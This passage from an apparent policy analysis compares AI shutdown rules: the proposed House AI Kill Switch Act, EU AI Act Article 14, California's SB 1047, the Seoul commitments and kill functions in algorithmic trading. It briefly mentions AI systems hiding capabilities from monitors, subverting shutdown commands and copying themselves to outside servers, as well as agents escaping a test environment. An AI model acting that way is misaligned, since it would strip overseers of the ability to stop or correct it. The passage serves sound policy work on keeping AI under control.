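- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- an AI system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
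- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend

The loss-of-control category has no minimum level of harm. Read literally, it could cover an agent deleting one person's email against her instructions, if the model behind the agent met the bill's cost and revenue tests. Companies would have to report every covered incident within 15 days of learning about it.

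A company that received an order would have to notify the system's operators and users where practicable, and confirm to DHS that it had carried out the order. DHS would have to verify this through an audit, telemetry (data that the system reports about itself), an inspection or another forensic review. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If DHS didn't reply within five days, the request would fail. The bill has no procedure for approving a restart.

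The penalty is up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Even the lower figure exceeds the roughly $1.4 million a day that the smallest covered company would earn from the technology. But a violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose kill switch turned out not to work might therefore owe nothing if it repaired the switch in time, which gives companies little reason to test the switch beforehand.

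The bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends in early January. Otherwise the bill lapses, and he would have to reintroduce it.

In September, Senator John Kennedy tried to fast-track a different bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would let companies decide whether to use the kill switch. Senator Rand Paul blocked the attempt and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The House bill's revenue test would exclude most such software, but any that relied on a covered model would still stop working when the model did.

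A third bill concerns the model's own behaviour. A new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Sanders' office.

### What the House bill would reach in practice

The refund agent's harness runs on the shop's own servers, and only the model belongs to an AI company. The bill would require that company to be able to suspend the shop's account, which would stop the agent from planning anything new. The bill wouldn't require the shop to be able to stop the harness, cancel sub-agents or empty the mail queue.

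Suspending a single account is nonetheless the most useful of the four capabilities. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. The government lifted the controls later that month. A company that can't block one group of users separately has to cut off everyone, which officials will hesitate to order.

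An emergency order would bind only the company involved in the incident, so the shop's gateway could still switch the agent to a competitor's model. DHS could require that company to notify the shop, but the shop would have to stop the agent itself. The bill's list of graded measures includes moving dependent operations to a backup system. That would help a hospital that loses its scheduling software, but it could also keep a misbehaving agent running.

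The largest uncertainty is how the bill would apply to openly released models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and the developer can't stop it. A developer that publishes weights but offers no hosted service would probably fall outside the bill. A developer that also offers a hosted service would have to be able to "stop inference of a covered technology", with no exception for copies on other people's machines. If DHS applied that strictly, the largest companies could no longer release weights, but if DHS applied it only to copies the company hosts, downloaded copies would keep running. The bill requires DHS to consider how companies make weights available when it updates the definitions, but doesn't specify whether downloaded copies are covered. The same difficulty would arise if a model copied itself to outside servers, which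 models have already tried to do, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*.

The bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. It covers only technology offered to outsiders, and it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach involved an unreleased model and began inside a test. DHS could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents left their controlled environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in such an environment. Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems the incident caused, so its sponsors should state in the text that it covers incidents of this kind.

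### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, border control and access to essential services, as well as AI built into regulated products. A shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the current rule on human oversight. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", so that it comes to a halt in a safe state. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so people can disagree about how much control a particular system needs.

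This is broader than the House bill in that it applies to the whole system, not just the model. If an agent's process exits and Kubernetes restarts it ten seconds later, the system hasn't plausibly come to a halt. The designer must also consider what happens after the stop to ensure a "safe state", for example whether an insulin pump should give no insulin or a basic dose.

The system's supplier can build in the stop control or specify measures for the customer to put in place. In the second case, the supplier may leave restart policies and failover settings to the customer, so its instructions need to mention them.

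AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, calls for a mechanism that deactivates the AI system immediately and a business continuity plan that restores the process the system supported. The two conflict if the plan restores the process by restarting the AI. The plan should use other means, such as having staff process applications by hand, until somebody has approved a restart.

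AESIA also proposes a "forced error" mode, in which a system under test deliberately produces wrong results, such as an unsuitable insulin dose, to check whether its overseers notice. A drill of the stop button alone would not test detection, which accounted for most of the delay at OpenAI.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a week beforehand through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates to 24 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

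| High-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in hiring or education | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before these dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). National authorities have had enforcement powers since August 2026, but they can't yet penalise a company under Article 14 for lacking a stop button.

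### Earlier attempts in California and Seoul

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to have the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy or modified version of the model that the developer controlled. The words "controlled by a developer" excluded copies that other people had downloaded, which settled the question that the House bill leaves open. SB 1047 would also have required data centres to be able to shut down the machines of any customer who rented enough computing power to train such a model.

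California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by the risk of their uses. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but doesn't require a shutdown capability. On 16 November 2026 the state sued OpenAI. Blycha and colleagues describe the suit as alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A ruling could influence what counts as adequate before Congress acts.

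In May 2024, 16 AI companies signed voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below those levels. Many then published safety frameworks. The commitments don't require companies to be able to stop a model that is already running, though some news reports called them a kill-switch agreement.

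### Kill functions in algorithmic trading

Financial regulators have imposed more precise duties on automated trading for years. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010 and later enforced it against Knight Capital. The rule requires brokers with direct access to a stock market to have automatic checks that reject an order before it reaches the market if the order would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or appears to be an error or a duplicate. The rule doesn't mention a kill switch. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

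The EU's equivalent, a 2017 regulation called RTS 6, does require a "kill functionality". A trading firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every market it is connected to. It must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Its monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds, and it must regularly compare its own records of open orders with those of the markets and brokers it uses.

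An inspector can test these duties by sending a hundred orders to a test market, using the kill function and counting how many remain open. The wording "shut down such technology" offers no comparable test. The trading rules also target the point where harm occurs, because RTS 6 requires the firm to withdraw orders its software has already sent. The shop failed to do the equivalent when it killed the agent's process but left 2,100 emails in the queue.

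Trading is an easier case than AI agents because orders have a standard form and the market keeps a definitive list of open orders. An AI agent can act through hundreds of services, many of which keep no such list or don't let customers cancel anything. The kill function also can't reverse a completed trade.

### Ending an agent's legal authority

Suppose the shop can't stop one copy of its agent because the network connection to that machine has failed. Under the "legal kill switch" that Blycha and colleagues propose, the shop could still end the copy's authority in the registry. A contract-like document would set out that authority, and software would evaluate the document under the law in force at the time. A payment service that checked the registry would refuse the copy's next refund, even though the copy was still running and its password still worked.

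This resembles revoking a token, but a token shows only that an agent may use a service. Blycha and colleagues argue that current protocols can't establish who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly gave it authority. If the shop ends the agent's authority at 09:10 and the payment service pays a refund at 09:11, the registry would help determine who bears the loss.

A similar legal problem arises with human agents. If a company dismisses its buyer, it may still have to pay for goods the buyer then orders from a supplier who had no reason to know about the dismissal. Withdrawing an agent's authority privately is not enough. A registry could serve as notice to everyone, but only if the services the agent deals with check it. Blycha and colleagues want organisations to admit only registered agents, and they list participants outside the framework among its limits.

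Legal revocation also shouldn't let a company avoid responsibility for an agent it has failed to stop. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A court could similarly hold the shop responsible for harm its agent did after 09:10, particularly if the shop had built no reliable way to stop it.

### Which texts require evidence of a complete stop

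| Text | Status | Ability required | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Stop a model or cut off its users | The company's confirmation, then a DHS check that it obeyed the order |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Passed, not yet applicable | Halt a high-risk system in a safe state | None for an individual stop |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed | Stop training and every copy the developer controls | None for an individual stop |
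| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | None for a running model | None |
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | In force | Block orders that exceed set limits | Immediate reports of completed trades, and yearly certification |
| RTS 6 | In force | Cancel any or all unexecuted orders | Comparison of the firm's records with those of markets and brokers |

None of these texts requires proof of quiescence. The House bill comes closest among the AI texts because it requires someone other than the company to check, but the check covers only compliance with the order. If DHS ordered a provider to stop inference and all its servers stopped, the provider would pass the audit even if its customers' agents were still sending queued emails and payments. DHS could require more, since the four capabilities in the bill are only examples, but a provider can't inspect its customers' systems.

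RTS 6 gives a firm what it needs to check that a stop is complete: an identifier for each pending action, the name of whoever is responsible for it, and an outside record for comparison. But it doesn't require a certificate of a complete stop either. Lawmakers could adapt this for companies that deploy agents by requiring them to be able to cancel any action their agents have requested but nobody has yet carried out, and then to confirm the result with the services involved. The duty would fall on the deploying company, which controls the agent, instead of the provider, which controls only the model. It would be a real burden for a small company, so it would make sense to begin with agents that can make payments or operate essential services.
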